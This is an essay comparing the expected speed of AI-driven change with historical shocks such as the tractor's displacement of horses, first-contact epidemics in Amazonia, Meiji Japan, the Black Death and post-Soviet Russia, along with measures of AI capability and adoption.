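James Watt measured his steam engines in horsepower to sell them. DeLong (2026) explains in *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s* that mine owners and millers knew what a team of horses could do. Steam put horses out of work on some routes. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, the number of coaches running daily between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But people and goods still had to get to and from the railway stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled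 between 1851 and 1901.

In a short essay called *Horses* (2025), Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, writes that engines improved steadily for two centuries, but 90 percent of the horses in the United States disappeared between 1930 and 1950. He thinks his own work has followed the same pattern. He used to answer technical questions from new colleagues, and most of these questions stopped within months of Claude becoming good enough to answer some of them.

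The official counts show a slower decline. The table combines figures from *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) and *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001).

| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | almost 26 million | 11% |
| 1930 | 19 million | 40% |
| 1940 | 14 million | 65% |
| 1950 | 8 million | 88% |
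| 1960 | under 3 million | 97% |

Between 1930 and 1950 the number fell by about 60 percent. It did fall by nearly 90 percent between its peak of 26.7 million in 1918 and 1960, but that took 42 years. The decline in cities would have supported Jones better, since the number of horses kept off farms dropped from about 2.1 million in 1920 to 380,000 in 1925.

He could also make a better argument about farms. Olmstead and Rhode point out that a horse is a long-lived asset, so the number of horses alive reflects what farmers decided years ago. Breeding is a better guide to what they were deciding at the time. In six important breeding states, registrations of stallions and jacks (male donkeys, used to breed mules) peaked around 1915, and by the mid-1920s they were typically below a third of their level a decade earlier. Horses still supplied most of the power on farms, but only about 15 to 30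 percent of new power. The average age of the existing animals rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12 in 1935.

So the decision was made quickly, but the replacement happened slowly. Someone tracking AI's effects on work might likewise learn more from how many beginners firms hire than from how many people they dismiss. In *Import AI 458*, the text of a 2026 lecture, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reports that AI has already changed how many people the company expects to hire for some teams.

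*Learning (more) from horse employment history* explains how steady progress led to that decision. Suppose a horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles, while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but the horse is relatively better at ploughing. If a farmer with three acres to plough gives one to the horse, the tractor has time to haul an extra 10 ton-miles, which is the horse's entire contribution.

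In an example with invented prices, the horse earns its owner 60 cents a day at a haulage rate of 6 cents a ton-mile, and costs 50 cents a day to keep. If competition from tractors lowers the rate by a cent a year, the horse makes money this year, breaks even next year and loses money the year after, even though it works as well as it ever did.

Each farm reached that point at a different time. Early tractors couldn't cultivate between rows of growing crops, and small cotton and tobacco farms in the South kept their mules longest. In 1940 more than half of American farms still had draft animals and no tractor, and fewer than 5 percent had only a tractor. The national number of draft animals fell gradually because farmers made millions of abrupt decisions at different times over decades.

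Chess had far fewer such obstacles. Under the standard rating system, a player's expected score rises from about 9 percent against an opponent rated 400 points higher to about 91 percent against one rated 400 points lower. A program that gains a steady 50 points a year would cover that range against the same opponent in 16 years, with most of the rise in its expected score coming in the middle years. AI at work will probably fall between chess and farming. A company can send the same improved model to every customer in a day, but the customers' work differs as much as farms did.

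### Why people are not horses

In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) reports that the comparison with horses was among the most common objections to his claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would not make human labour worthless. The economist Wassily Leontief used the same comparison in 1966 to warn about workers. He seemed to be right in 1982, when American unemployment passed 10 percent, but it has generally stayed well below that level since. People could still share the horses' fate, but Leontief's failed warning shows that the analogy can't predict when.

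The tractor offers a fairer comparison, because it replaced people as well as animals. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 it had replaced about 23 million draft animals and saved the labour of at least 1.7 million people, about a quarter of those then working on farms. The people could move to towns and learn other trades, and some of them owned the tractors. They could also vote. Land that had grown horse feed now produced more food, which lowered prices, and farmers pressed the government for help.

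Owning property protects only those who own enough of it, retraining only while there is a job that AI can't do better for less, and a vote only while the government still has to respond to voters. People will also encounter AI in very different jobs. DeLong's piece notes that the most common job in the Bay Area is home health aide, not AI-systems architect.

Cheaper goods are another possible protection, though they didn't save the horse. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, but stables, vets and the farmer's time still had to be paid for. AI could cut a wider range of living costs than the tractor did, which the writer of the horse essay concedes would weaken the analogy. In reply to readers, the writer sketches a toy model in which companies can invest either in tools for people or in full automation. With labour's share set at two-thirds, a common assumption, its equations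 reduce to:

wage growth = 1.5 × growth in what people can do with tools − 0.5 × growth in full automation

If full automation improves by 10 percent a year and people's tools by 2 percent, wages fall by about 2 percent a year. If the tools improve by 4 percent, wages rise by about 1 percent. Wages depend on how much faster machines improve on their own than as tools for people. The numbers are only illustrative, but the model is a better guide to what to measure than the horse analogy.

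### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) also centers on a gap between two speeds. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine that all the discoveries and inventions made between 1925 and 2025 had arrived in the ten years after 1925. In that decade, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. Astronauts land on the Moon in mid-1929. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within a day, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

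If thought, debate, elections and friendships also ran ten times faster, the same history would take less time, and the speed alone would not be a problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that technology might accelerate while people don't. They suggest a second version, in which the century keeps its normal length but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, so the inventions arrive on the usual dates but nobody has time to understand them.

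Institutions have fixed schedules as well. American regulators must announce advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, which may be part of why a key meeting on a Covid vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results. Research would also speed up unevenly, with mathematics and computer science advancing more than fields that depend on slow experiments, such as drug development. A society could therefore get the means to design a dangerous molecule well before it had tested a treatment.

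They think this is likely to happen. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. They estimate that developers were using about 4.5 times as much computing power each year to train leading models, that better methods made that power about 3 times as effective, and that improvements after the main training added another factor of 3. Multiplied together, these factors give about a fortyfold gain per year. Once AI could substitute for researchers, total research effort would grow at closer to AI's pace.

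The argument is weakest where it assumes that more research effort will bring discoveries sooner. A thousand times as many chemists would not make a one-year trial finish sooner. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked AI researchers whether AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Opinion was divided. The median respondent didn't expect such an acceleration overall, but gave it substantial credence. Answers had barely changed since 2016.

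But the argument for preparing doesn't depend on a full tenfold speedup. If technology moved only three times faster and legislatures stayed as they are, a law that now takes 11 years would arrive after 33 years' worth of change at today's pace.

### What the measurements of AI show

AI capability has grown very quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a system can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Epoch AI, a research group, combines scores from more than 40 tests into a single index.

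| | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-5, August 2025 | Highest in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's task length | 3.5 minutes | 214 minutes | at least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| Epoch's index | 126 | 150 | 167 (GPT-6 Astra) |

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete 50% of the time had doubled every 89 days since 2024. It later corrected a modelling choice and lowered some recent values by up to a fifth. A bigger problem is that METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable, because it has too few tasks that long. Most jobs also require a much higher success rate than 50%, and most of what people do at work is harder than a tidy task with a clear score. The figures are good evidence that AI is improving fast, but they don't reliably show when it could replace a particular worker.

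Adoption has been much slower. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, based on the same Census Bureau question. If the share kept rising by half a point a month, it would reach 50 percent in early 2031. Growth may well speed up, as it does in the middle of an S-curve, but the figure also counts firms that use AI only for minor tasks such as tidying emails.

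The two speeds could converge if AI began to speed up its own development. Clark expects systems that can design their own successors by December 2028. Anthropic rated its own AI research and development with help from its models, and concluded that Claude "led" 26 percent of it in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February.

So far this hasn't shown up as sustained acceleration. Clark says the growth rate of AI progress as a whole is increasing. Epoch's index began rising faster in 2024, but it has since risen by a fairly steady 14 points a year, in data up to September 2026. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results.

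A lot of automation can produce so little acceleration because the work that isn't automated still takes as long as before. If coding takes half of a research team's time and AI makes it ten times faster, a project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the time it used to, so the team works less than twice as fast. Even instant coding would only double its speed. Clark himself says that people often slow the AI systems down because they have to check the work. By the same arithmetic, progress could speed up sharply once AI could do the checking too, as Atlantic crossings did once aeroplanes had the range. A steady index is therefore only weak evidence that progress won't speed up sharply in the next few years. The index might also be steady because problems are getting harder and AI's help is making up for it.

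On this evidence, AI capabilities are already changing abruptly by the standards of any institution that takes years to pass a law, but most people's working lives are not. Abrupt change could still begin in particular trades with little warning.

### Four ways of being unable to go back

A 1999 survey found more than 5 million horses in the United States, almost all of them kept for recreation. But the country could not easily return to farming with horses, because the land that once fed them has gone to other uses. At the peak in 1915, horses and mules ate the produce of 93 million acres of cropland. People worry that AI could cause at least four kinds of irreversible change, and the technologies that societies have abandoned or held back provide a partial test of each.

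**Human extinction** is the only outcome that is irreversible by definition. Past cases of people giving up a technology offer no reassurance about it, because people had to survive to give the technology up. Even the extinction of a virus is less final. The last natural case of smallpox was in 1977, but laboratories kept samples, and in 2018 Canadian scientists reported that they had rebuilt a related extinct virus, horsepox, from DNA ordered by post. Horsepox could come back because humans had kept a record of it and wanted to rebuild it, but humanity could not count on another species to do the same for us.

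**Entrenched power** means a ruler or group that nobody can remove. MacAskill and Moorhouse include takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among the main dangers. Such a regime would not necessarily last for ever, but past cases of governments giving up powerful weapons offer little reason to expect it to disarm. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them around 1990, and Japan's shoguns kept gun-making under tight control for more than two centuries, although historians disagree about how far guns disappeared. In both cases the people in charge thought that they would be safer. A ruler who relied on AI to watch opponents and command the police would have the opposite incentive. Past dictators also needed soldiers, who could refuse to fire, and AI might remove that check.

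**Lost skills** can usually be recovered, but it takes time and money. The United States stopped making Fogbank, a secret material for nuclear warheads, around 1989. When it needed more in the 2000s, it had few records and few of the original staff, and engineers took years to work out how to make it again. Fogbank was only one material, and the government had plenty of money and no immediate need for it. A hospital that lost its AI system would need doctors who could diagnose patients that afternoon. As with the ageing horses, a profession that stops training beginners may look healthy for twenty years and then have nobody left who can teach. Loss of skills is also the easiest of the four to prevent, since a government can pay people to keep practising, as armed forces do with map-reading.

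The most common reason for thinking that AI is here to stay is that **people can't unlearn how to build it**. South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons but still knew how to make them. Yet people don't always use what they know how to do. Nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972. Concorde stopped flying in 2003, and two decades later no other supersonic airliner had replaced it in regular service. After the Great Pyramid, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 but, as far as anyone knows, have refrained from cloning people.

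Most of these technologies lost money, or few people badly wanted them. AI systems that work well are profitable and useful to almost everyone, including armies, so the precedents are weaker than they seem. Fogbank is also a poor guide, because a trained AI system is a file that anyone who has it can copy exactly, without the skill of the people who made it. No developer can recall a model that thousands of strangers have downloaded.

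Governments would find it far easier to hold back an AI system that doesn't exist yet than to withdraw one that has been released. Only a few companies have the money for the enormous data centres and specialised chips needed to train the most advanced systems, and those companies can stop a training run, as OpenAI did more than once in 2026.

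## How societies have responded to abrupt change they could not undo

Villagers in the Amazon could not stop measles the way a company can stop a training run, and Japan's shogun could not keep steamships away from his coast. Cases like these show how people responded to changes they could neither prevent nor reverse, and how they fared afterwards. Most of the evidence is stories, often written down by outsiders, but for Amazonia there are also counts of how many people lived and died.

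### The first decade after contact

More than 50 indigenous societies in the Amazon still live in isolation, so first contacts with outsiders still happen. *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) collects records of 117 epidemics that struck 59 societies between 1875 and 2008 and killed more than 11,000 people. Most were outbreaks of measles, influenza or malaria. In the median epidemic, 18 percent of the population died within a year. The mean was 25 percent and the highest was 97 percent.

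A small, isolated society can suffer the same epidemic more than once without becoming safer. In a city of more than 250,000 people, measles never quite dies out, so most people catch it as children and are immune afterwards. In a village, it infects almost everybody, runs out of people to infect and disappears. If it doesn't return for a lifetime, everyone who was immune will have died by then.

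Even so, epidemics tended to become less deadly as the years passed. Walker and colleagues fitted this curve to the records, with *t* as the number of years since the first lasting peaceful contact:

share of the population that dies in a year = 0.26 × e^(−0.036*t*)

The curve gives a death rate of 26 percent at contact, 13 percent after 20 years and about 1 percent after a century. It accounts for only 19 percent of the variation between epidemics, so it would not have predicted the death rate in any particular village. First contacts also became less deadly over the twentieth century. A fuller model puts the death rate at 24 percent for a contact in 1963 and predicts 10 percent for one in 2015.

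The effects of immunity and medical care can't be separated using the records. But in four contacts in Paraguay and Peru that the paper also describes, outcomes seem to have depended mostly on the carers.

| Group | Care | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Puerto Barra Ache, contacted in 1979 | A missionary family moved in and stayed | 0 of 35 |
| Northern Ache, contacted in 1978 | Missionaries and anthropologists gave antibiotics and food | 1 of 25 |
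| An Ache community, 1975 | Missionaries gave care for a year, then went on holiday | "many" |
| Yora | Missionaries gave care for up to six months, then took leave | dozens within a few weeks |

These groups were small, and the care was not assigned at random. Still, the deaths in two of them just after the missionaries left are hard to explain unless the care had been keeping people alive. Walker and colleagues conclude that a contact team should commit to staying for years or even decades.

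*Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America* (Hamilton, Walker and Kesler, 2014) uses censuses of the 238 contacted societies in Brazil to trace how their populations changed before and after contact. Where earlier estimates existed, the population some decades before contact had been about 5.5 times larger than at contact. Populations with good records then shrank by another 43 percent on average, and reached their lowest point 8.6 years after contact. Most soon began to grow, typically at about 4 percent a year, among the fastest rates known for any human population. One reason is that epidemics mostly killed the very young and the old, so a large share of the survivors could have children. Some groups also grew by merging with others.

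These averages come from different sets of societies, but combining them gives a rough recovery time. A society of 550 people would have 100 members left at contact and 57 at its lowest point. Growing 4 percent a year from there, it would get back to 100 in about 14 years and to 550 in about 58. At 2.8 percent, the rate in the paper's model, full recovery would take 82 years, and by then few living people would remember the society as it had been.

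The speed of the loss also varied. *The Articulation of the Indigenous Peoples of Brazil* reports that the Munduruku lost 93 percent of their population over 81 years, while the Nambikwara lost 90 percent in eight years. When a population falls that quickly, its healers and storytellers can die along with the children they were teaching.

Hamilton's figures all describe societies that survived. About 75 percent of the societies known in Brazil when Europeans arrived have died out, so they have no recovery time to measure. Genetic studies also miss groups that left no survivors, because the DNA comes from descendants. *Population Histories and Genomic Diversity of South American Natives* estimates that effective population size, a measure of how many people pass on their genes, fell by about 90 percent on average after colonisation among the peoples it covers.

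Disease was also only part of what happened to them. *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* contrasts two explanations of the collapse. The "virgin soil" hypothesis attributes it mainly to unfamiliar germs, while the "Black Legend" hypothesis treats disease as one cause among several, including war, killing and falling birth rates. These causes can reinforce each other. According to *Afro-Indigenous Cosmographies of Mobility*, Portuguese colonists in what is now the Brazilian state of Roraima forced people from different groups into shared settlements in the late eighteenth century, where epidemics killed many of them. Survivors revolted and fled. Scattering is a sensible response to a contagious disease, but the Portuguese began punishing people for it by sending them as prisoners to parts of the Amazon from which they could not escape.

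### Whether repeated shocks make a society tougher

The Amazonian villages lost their immunity between epidemics, but other kinds of experience might last longer. In *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024) compared 154 population downturns in 16 regions over the past 30,000 years. They inferred population changes from radiocarbon dates, assuming that periods with more dated remains had more people.

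They scored each downturn on resistance, meaning how little the population fell, and on resilience, meaning how much of the loss it had made up by the end. Suppose an index of population starts at 100, falls to 60 and ends at 90. The formulas give:

- resistance = 1 − (2 × 40) ÷ (100 + 40) = 0.43
- resilience = (2 × 40) ÷ (40 + 10) − 1 = 0.60

The median resilience in the study was 0.64, so this would be a fairly ordinary recovery. Populations with more frequent downturns scored higher on both measures. Farmers and herders had downturns more often than people who lived by marine foraging or a mixture of methods. The researchers speculate that survivors learned more about their land, built stronger ties with neighbours and passed this knowledge on.

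I would not rely much on this result, partly because the paper calculates frequency by dividing a downturn's place in its region's sequence by the length of that downturn. The fourth downturn in a region has a frequency of 80 per thousand years if it lasted 50 years, but 10 if it lasted 400. If short downturns also tend to be shallow, some of the link between frequency and resistance comes from this calculation. The study also left out regions that had no significant downturns, which might have been the most resilient.

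The median downturn lasted 98 years, so few downturns were abrupt for the people living through them. A population that coped well with repeated droughts may also have learned how to handle drought without becoming better prepared for other shocks, such as measles.

### Steel axes on Cape York

The Yir Yoront, who lived on the west coast of Cape York Peninsula in northern Australia, faced a shock from a better tool, the steel axe. The anthropologist Lauriston Sharp, who worked in the area from 1933 to 1935, argued in *Steel axes for stone-age Australians* (1952) that steel axes were undermining the whole society.

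Métraux's *The Revolution of the Ax* explains why so much of Yir Yoront life depended on the stone axe. The Yir Yoront had no suitable stone, so they traded spears tipped with stingray spines for it, and they met their trading partners at initiation ceremonies. Only men owned axes. Women, who used them most, had to borrow them from a husband, father or uncle, and young men had to ask their elders. The stone axe was also one clan's totem and helped tie that clan to its ancestors and its land.

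Then, without warning, missionaries began giving steel axes to people who worked for them or whom they wanted to please, including women and the young. Trade carried the axes to people far from any mission. People had more free time, which according to Sharp they spent sleeping. Older men now had to borrow axes from women and juniors. Trading partners had less reason to meet, so the ceremonies became duller. Two clans claimed the steel axe, one because its totem was the stone axe and the other because its totem was a white ghost, which people associated with Europeans.

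Sharp predicted that the Yir Yoront would give up their totemic beliefs entirely and become either aggressive or apathetic. In 1968 John Taylor went to check this prediction at Edward River, a former mission where some of the people Sharp had studied were living. He reports in *Goods and Gods* that adults and children there could still recite their totems without hesitation, and that men still owned the axes and women still borrowed them.

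People there had changed their beliefs where they needed to. In one old myth, two brothers set fire to a hut full of sleepers. People added a few sentences to explain the origin of all the races, saying that white people had jumped out first, unburnt, and the others had been burnt to different degrees. When the government built permanent houses, families could no longer abandon a home after a death, as they had with the old bush shelters. So they invented a "house opening", with a feast and dances partly based on those of Torres Strait Islanders, after which another family could move in.

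Taylor thinks Sharp was wrong to treat the totems as a complete catalogue of the world, with no room for new entries. Sharp had recorded more than 220 totems for one clan of about 40 people. If the other 25 clans had as many, the full list would have had about 5,000 items, and Taylor could not find lists anywhere near that long. He understood totems as labels for events in myths, and nobody expected one clan or even one people to know every myth. People assumed that Europeans had their own stories for pigs, aeroplanes and tall buildings. In his account, the anxiety Sharp saw was mostly about getting a regular supply of European goods, and the people at Edward River solved that by inviting the Anglicans to set up a mission.

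This is good evidence against Sharp's prediction, but a system of belief can survive a change that badly harms the people who hold it. By 1988 Taylor was also describing widespread alcohol abuse, rape, neglected children and fights that often ended in killings. He doesn't explain where these problems came from. People at Edward River said they had no story for alcohol and so did not yet know how to use it. Taylor's evidence also comes mostly from neighbours of the Yir Yoront, since only some of the residents were Yir Yoront.

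Axes had different effects elsewhere. The ethnographer Allan Holmberg handed them out among the Siriono of Bolivia, who could then collect much more wild honey. They made more mead from it, got drunk more often, and fought over who had received an axe. The Tupari of Brazil told another ethnographer that axes had improved relations among them, because everyone now had enough to eat and nobody was jealous over food. But many Tupari died of diseases that the men caught while working for rubber collectors to earn the axes.

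Europeans brought violence to Cape York before they brought axes. About the North's *Battle of Mitchell River* describes two massacres of Aboriginal people by cattle drovers near that river in 1864–65. It doesn't identify the victims' groups, but the Yir Yoront lived in the same area. Any account that begins with the axes leaves out seventy years in which people had good reason to be anxious about Europeans.

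### The Crow after the buffalo

The Crow of the northern American plains lived by hunting buffalo, and men won respect by counting coups, which were recognised feats of war such as touching an armed enemy or taking a horse from inside an enemy camp. By the mid-1880s hide hunters had killed nearly all the buffalo, and the US government had confined the Crow to a reservation and stopped the fighting between tribes.

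Decades after the buffalo disappeared, the Crow chief Plenty Coups told his life story to the writer Frank Linderman, but he would not go beyond their loss. "After this nothing happened," he said. Yet he had since farmed, run a store and travelled to Washington to defend Crow land.

In *Radical Hope* (2006), the philosopher Jonathan Lear asks what Plenty Coups could have meant by saying that nothing happened after the Crow's old way of life ended. Lear proposes that the acts which had made up a good life were no longer possible, even as failures, which is a stronger claim than that the Crow were very unhappy. A warrior used to plant a coup-stick in the ground to show that he would not retreat past it. On a reservation at peace, a man could still plant the stick, but he could not hold his position because nobody could advance on him. Cooking a meal had been part of getting a family ready for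 the hunt or the fight, but it no longer served that purpose. If events are things that matter within such a life, then nothing happened after that life ended.

The Crow had some warning from a dream that Plenty Coups had in the 1850s, when he was about nine. In it, the buffalo vanished into a hole in the ground and strange spotted animals, which he later recognised as cattle, came out in their place. A storm then knocked down every tree in a forest except the home of the chickadee, a small bird that listens and learns from others. The elders took this to mean that white people would take over the plains and that the Crow should learn from what happened to other tribes. The Crow allied with the United States, and some served as army scouts in 1876. Lear uses the term "radical hope" for their trust that some good life would be possible, although they did not yet have the concepts to describe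 it.

The alliance brought the Crow limited benefits. An 1851 treaty had recognised more than 30 million acres as Crow land, and their reservation now covers a little over 2 million. The reservation is part of their old territory, while many other peoples lost all of theirs, but it is hard to say how much of this difference is due to the Crow's strategy.

Lear's argument rests heavily on one remark by Plenty Coups, which reached print through interpreters and a white author, Linderman. Plenty Coups may have been grieving, or may not have wanted to discuss the reservation with Linderman. Lear acknowledges this and says he is exploring what the words could mean.

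Later events suggest that the old concepts still had some use. In 1941 the Crow revived the Sun Dance, which they had abandoned in the 1870s, by learning the ceremony from the Shoshone. During the Second World War Joe Medicine Crow touched an enemy soldier, took his weapon, led a war party and captured horses from German officers. When he came home, the elders recognised these as the four deeds that make a war chief. But by then sixty years had passed, and many of the people Lear writes about had died without a chance to do anything similar.

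### Japan from 1853

Japan had better information. The shogunate, the military government that had ruled since 1603, allowed the Dutch to trade at Nagasaki and learned from them that Britain had defeated China in the war of 1839–42. In 1844 the Dutch king wrote to recommend opening the country, and in 1852 the Dutch reported that an American squadron was on its way. The shogunate withdrew an order to fire on foreign ships and strengthened some of its coastal defences, but it had no agreed plan when Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with four warships in July 1853.

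By 1858 the shogunate, Japan's military government, had signed treaties that opened several ports, limited the country's tariffs and let foreign consuls try their own citizens. Many samurai, the hereditary warriors, wanted to drive the foreigners out. In 1863 the domain of Chōshū fired on foreign ships, and the domain of Satsuma fought a British squadron, which burned part of its main town. Both domains learned from these defeats that they could not win by force, and their losses were small enough to recover from. They bought Western weapons, sent students abroad, and in 1868 overthrew the shogunate in the emperor's name.

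The new government then moved fast, abolishing the domains in 1871, planning a national school system in 1872 and introducing conscription in 1873. Several of its leaders spent almost two years visiting America and Europe before deciding what to copy. The government hired foreign engineers and teachers on contract and replaced them with Japanese staff as soon as it could.

Japan's samurai lost their stipends and the right to wear swords in 1876. Thousands rebelled in Satsuma the following year, and a largely conscript army defeated them. Others did better. Samurai could read, and many had worked as administrators, so they could become officials, police officers or teachers. Foreign consular courts in Japan ended in 1899, and the country regained full control of its tariffs in 1911, more than half a century after signing it away.

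Japan was also lucky that in the 1860s the United States was fighting a civil war and Britain mostly wanted trade rather than territory. Not everyone the government ruled shared its control over the pace of change. The government annexed Hokkaido in 1869 and tried to turn the Ainu, who lived there by hunting and fishing, into Japanese-speaking farmers. In 1876 it forced Korea to sign the kind of treaty that Japan itself resented having accepted.

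### Free and bound labour after the Black Death

Plague reached Sicily in 1347 and spread across most of Europe by 1351. Many towns heard about it weeks or months in advance, but nobody knew what caused it. In February 1349, before the plague reached Strasbourg, townspeople there murdered hundreds of Jews, whom they accused of poisoning wells. Useful measures came only after later outbreaks. From 1377, for example, Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, made travellers from infected places wait a month before entering.

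The survivors of the plague had more land per person, and landlords had too few workers. England tried to freeze wages but failed, and by the middle of the fifteenth century a labourer's wages bought roughly twice as much as before the plague. In eastern Europe, lords increasingly bound peasants to the land. A Polish law of 1496 restricted how many peasants could leave a village, and a Russian code of 1649 let owners reclaim runaways however long ago they had left.

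A shortage of workers can lead to more freedom for them or less. When workers are scarce, free workers can ask for more, so lords gain more by keeping them unfree. The historian Robert Brenner argued in 1976 that the outcome depended on the balance of power between lords and peasants. Many villages in western Europe had long acted together against their lords, and peasants could often run away to a town. In eastern Europe, villages were generally less organised and towns were weaker.

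Other historians give more weight to the grain trade, because lords in Poland and Prussia could sell their peasants' grain to western cities. The harshest eastern laws came a century or more after the plague, which makes it hard to explain them by the plague alone. The east may also not have suffered the same shock. In 2022 a team led by Adam Izdebski used ancient pollen to see where farming had collapsed after 1347. It found a sharp decline in places such as Scandinavia and central Italy, but continued growth in much of Poland. The comparison between England and the east is therefore weaker evidence than it once seemed, but it still shows that a shortage of workers doesn't automatically free anybody.

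### Russian men in the 1990s

The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, and on 2 January 1992 the Russian government freed most prices, as it had announced about two months earlier. Prices rose roughly 25-fold during the year, wiping out most people's savings, and the government soon began to privatise thousands of companies. Russia had no nationwide war or famine, yet between 1990 and 1994 life expectancy fell from about 64 years to under 58 for men and from about 74 to 71 for women.

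Most of the extra deaths were among people of working age, from heart disease, accidents, violence, suicide and alcohol. Pensioners were often poorer than they were, so poverty alone does not explain the deaths well. Drinking clearly accounts for a large part of them. Mikhail Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol had raised men's life expectancy by about three years between 1984 and 1987. Some of those who died after it ended and vodka became cheap were people the campaign had kept alive a little longer.

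Researchers dispute whether the speed of reform also killed people. David Stuckler, Lawrence King and Martin McKee reported in 2009 that rapid mass privatisation in former communist countries was associated with a rise of about 13 percent in death rates among working-age men. The link was weaker where more people belonged to a union, church or other organisation. Other researchers reran the analysis with different assumptions about timing and found no reliable effect. The Czech Republic also privatised quickly, but life expectancy there rose.

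Besides paying wages, Soviet workplaces had provided housing, clinics and holidays, and men had made most of their friends there. Losing all this probably drove some men to drink, as the link with membership of organisations would suggest, but death certificates can't confirm this.

### What helped, and how many cases support it

| | Warning | Who set the pace | What survived | Outside help | Old roles |
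|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yir Yoront | None | Missionaries and traders | Clans and myths | Goods, on the missionaries' terms | Elders lost authority, at least for a time |
| Crow | Decades | Hide hunters and the US government | Chiefs, language, part of the land | An ally that also took land | Warriors had no wars |
| Japan | About ten years | Western navies, then Japan's own government | Officials, schools, the throne | Advisers whom Japan hired and dismissed | Samurai lost theirs, but many found related work |
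| Europe after the plague | Weeks or months | Nobody | Church, courts, landlords | None | Much the same, on new terms |
| Russia | Two months for prices | Its own government | A weakened state | Loans and economic advice | Many industrial jobs lost their pay and standing |

Some institutions survived in every case in the table, so their survival alone cannot explain why one society did better than another. The difference that matters is who controlled them, since Japanese officials used surviving institutions to reorganise the country, while Polish landlords used them to hold on to their peasants.

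Help from outsiders is the response with the best evidence, because people in Amazonia died when it stopped. Help worked there when it dealt with the immediate cause of death and lasted long enough. Foreign advisers also helped Japan, but under Japanese control. Loans to Russia did not prevent the deaths there, and on Cape York the goods that missions provided caused the abrupt change.

Control over the pace of change seems to have helped Japan, which could study foreign schools and armies before copying them. Russia's government had at least as much control in 1992 but chose to move quickly, so its control did not protect factory workers outside the capital. Control may help mainly when a government uses it to learn, but this inference rests on two countries that differed in many other ways.

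A long warning helped societies that could act on it, as when the Crow used theirs to choose an ally. Strasbourg had only a short warning and used it to commit a massacre. The clearest support for the claim that people suffer when their roles lose meaning comes from the Crow, mainly from one man's words. The Yir Yoront elders and the Russian workers also fit the claim, but simpler explanations could account for them, such as the elders' lost influence and the workers' access to cheap vodka. The only evidence that frequent shocks make a society tougher comes from Riris and colleagues, unless one counts the ports that learned to use quarantine.

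### The date on which one stops counting

Five well-known cases are not a fair sample, and written records come mostly from states and survivors. Japan left a huge archive in its own language, while the Yir Yoront appear in the notes of a few visitors. Even for the same society, an observer's judgement can depend on when it was made.

| Case | An earlier date | A later date |
|---|---|---|
| Edward River and its neighbours | 1935: beliefs apparently close to collapse | 1968: beliefs intact. 1988: frequent violence |
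| Crow | 1890: no buffalo, no raids, no Sun Dance | 1941: the Sun Dance returns |
| Japan | 1905: victory over Russia | 1945: defeat, with most large cities in ruins |
| English labourers | 1351: a law against higher wages | 1450: wages buy about twice as much |
| Russian men | 1994: life expectancy under 58 | 2019: life expectancy about 68 |

Cases often look better when judged later, partly because people do recover and partly because those who did worst are no longer there to ask. Japan is the exception. In 1905, many people elsewhere in Asia saw it as the best available example of how to survive the arrival of the West. But its reformers had built a strong army to keep foreigners from ruling the country, and by the 1930s its civilian governments could no longer control that army. Historians disagree about how far the choices of the Meiji period led to this loss of control.

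## Do warnings lead to preparation? Nuclear, pandemic and AI cases

The Dutch told Japan's shogunate in 1852 that American warships were coming, but it still had no agreed plan when the ships arrived a year later. People who compare AI to a foreseen disaster think governments are now wasting a warning in the same way. Most of them have in mind either Covid-19, which spread unnoticed while people carried on as normal, or the atomic bomb, which destroyed Hiroshima before most governments knew it existed.

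Both comparisons are arguments for preparing early. Past warnings can tell us something about whether people do prepare, and whether it helps.

### Think back to February 2020

The best-known version of the Covid comparison is in *Something big is happening in AI*, by the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer (2026). He recalls that in February 2020 a few people were talking about a virus overseas, and anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed a little odd. About three weeks later, he says, the whole world had changed. He thinks AI is now where Covid was that February, when warnings still sounded overblown.

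Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, says the essay has had more than 70 million readers and thinks its comparison with Covid fails immediately. He argues that Covid spread regardless of what institutions did, whereas AI has to get past markets, regulation, purchasing departments, liability rules and the ordinary slowness of organisations. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that’s the only thing*, agree that AI now finishes long, complex tasks at record speed, but they call the essay's tone and other conclusions irresponsible.

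Pavón's objection is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about diffusion. Both apply to an employer deciding whether to replace accountants, but not to a criminal who uses AI to break into a bank. Pavón also understates what institutions did about Covid, since New Zealand closed its border and kept the virus almost entirely out for well over a year.
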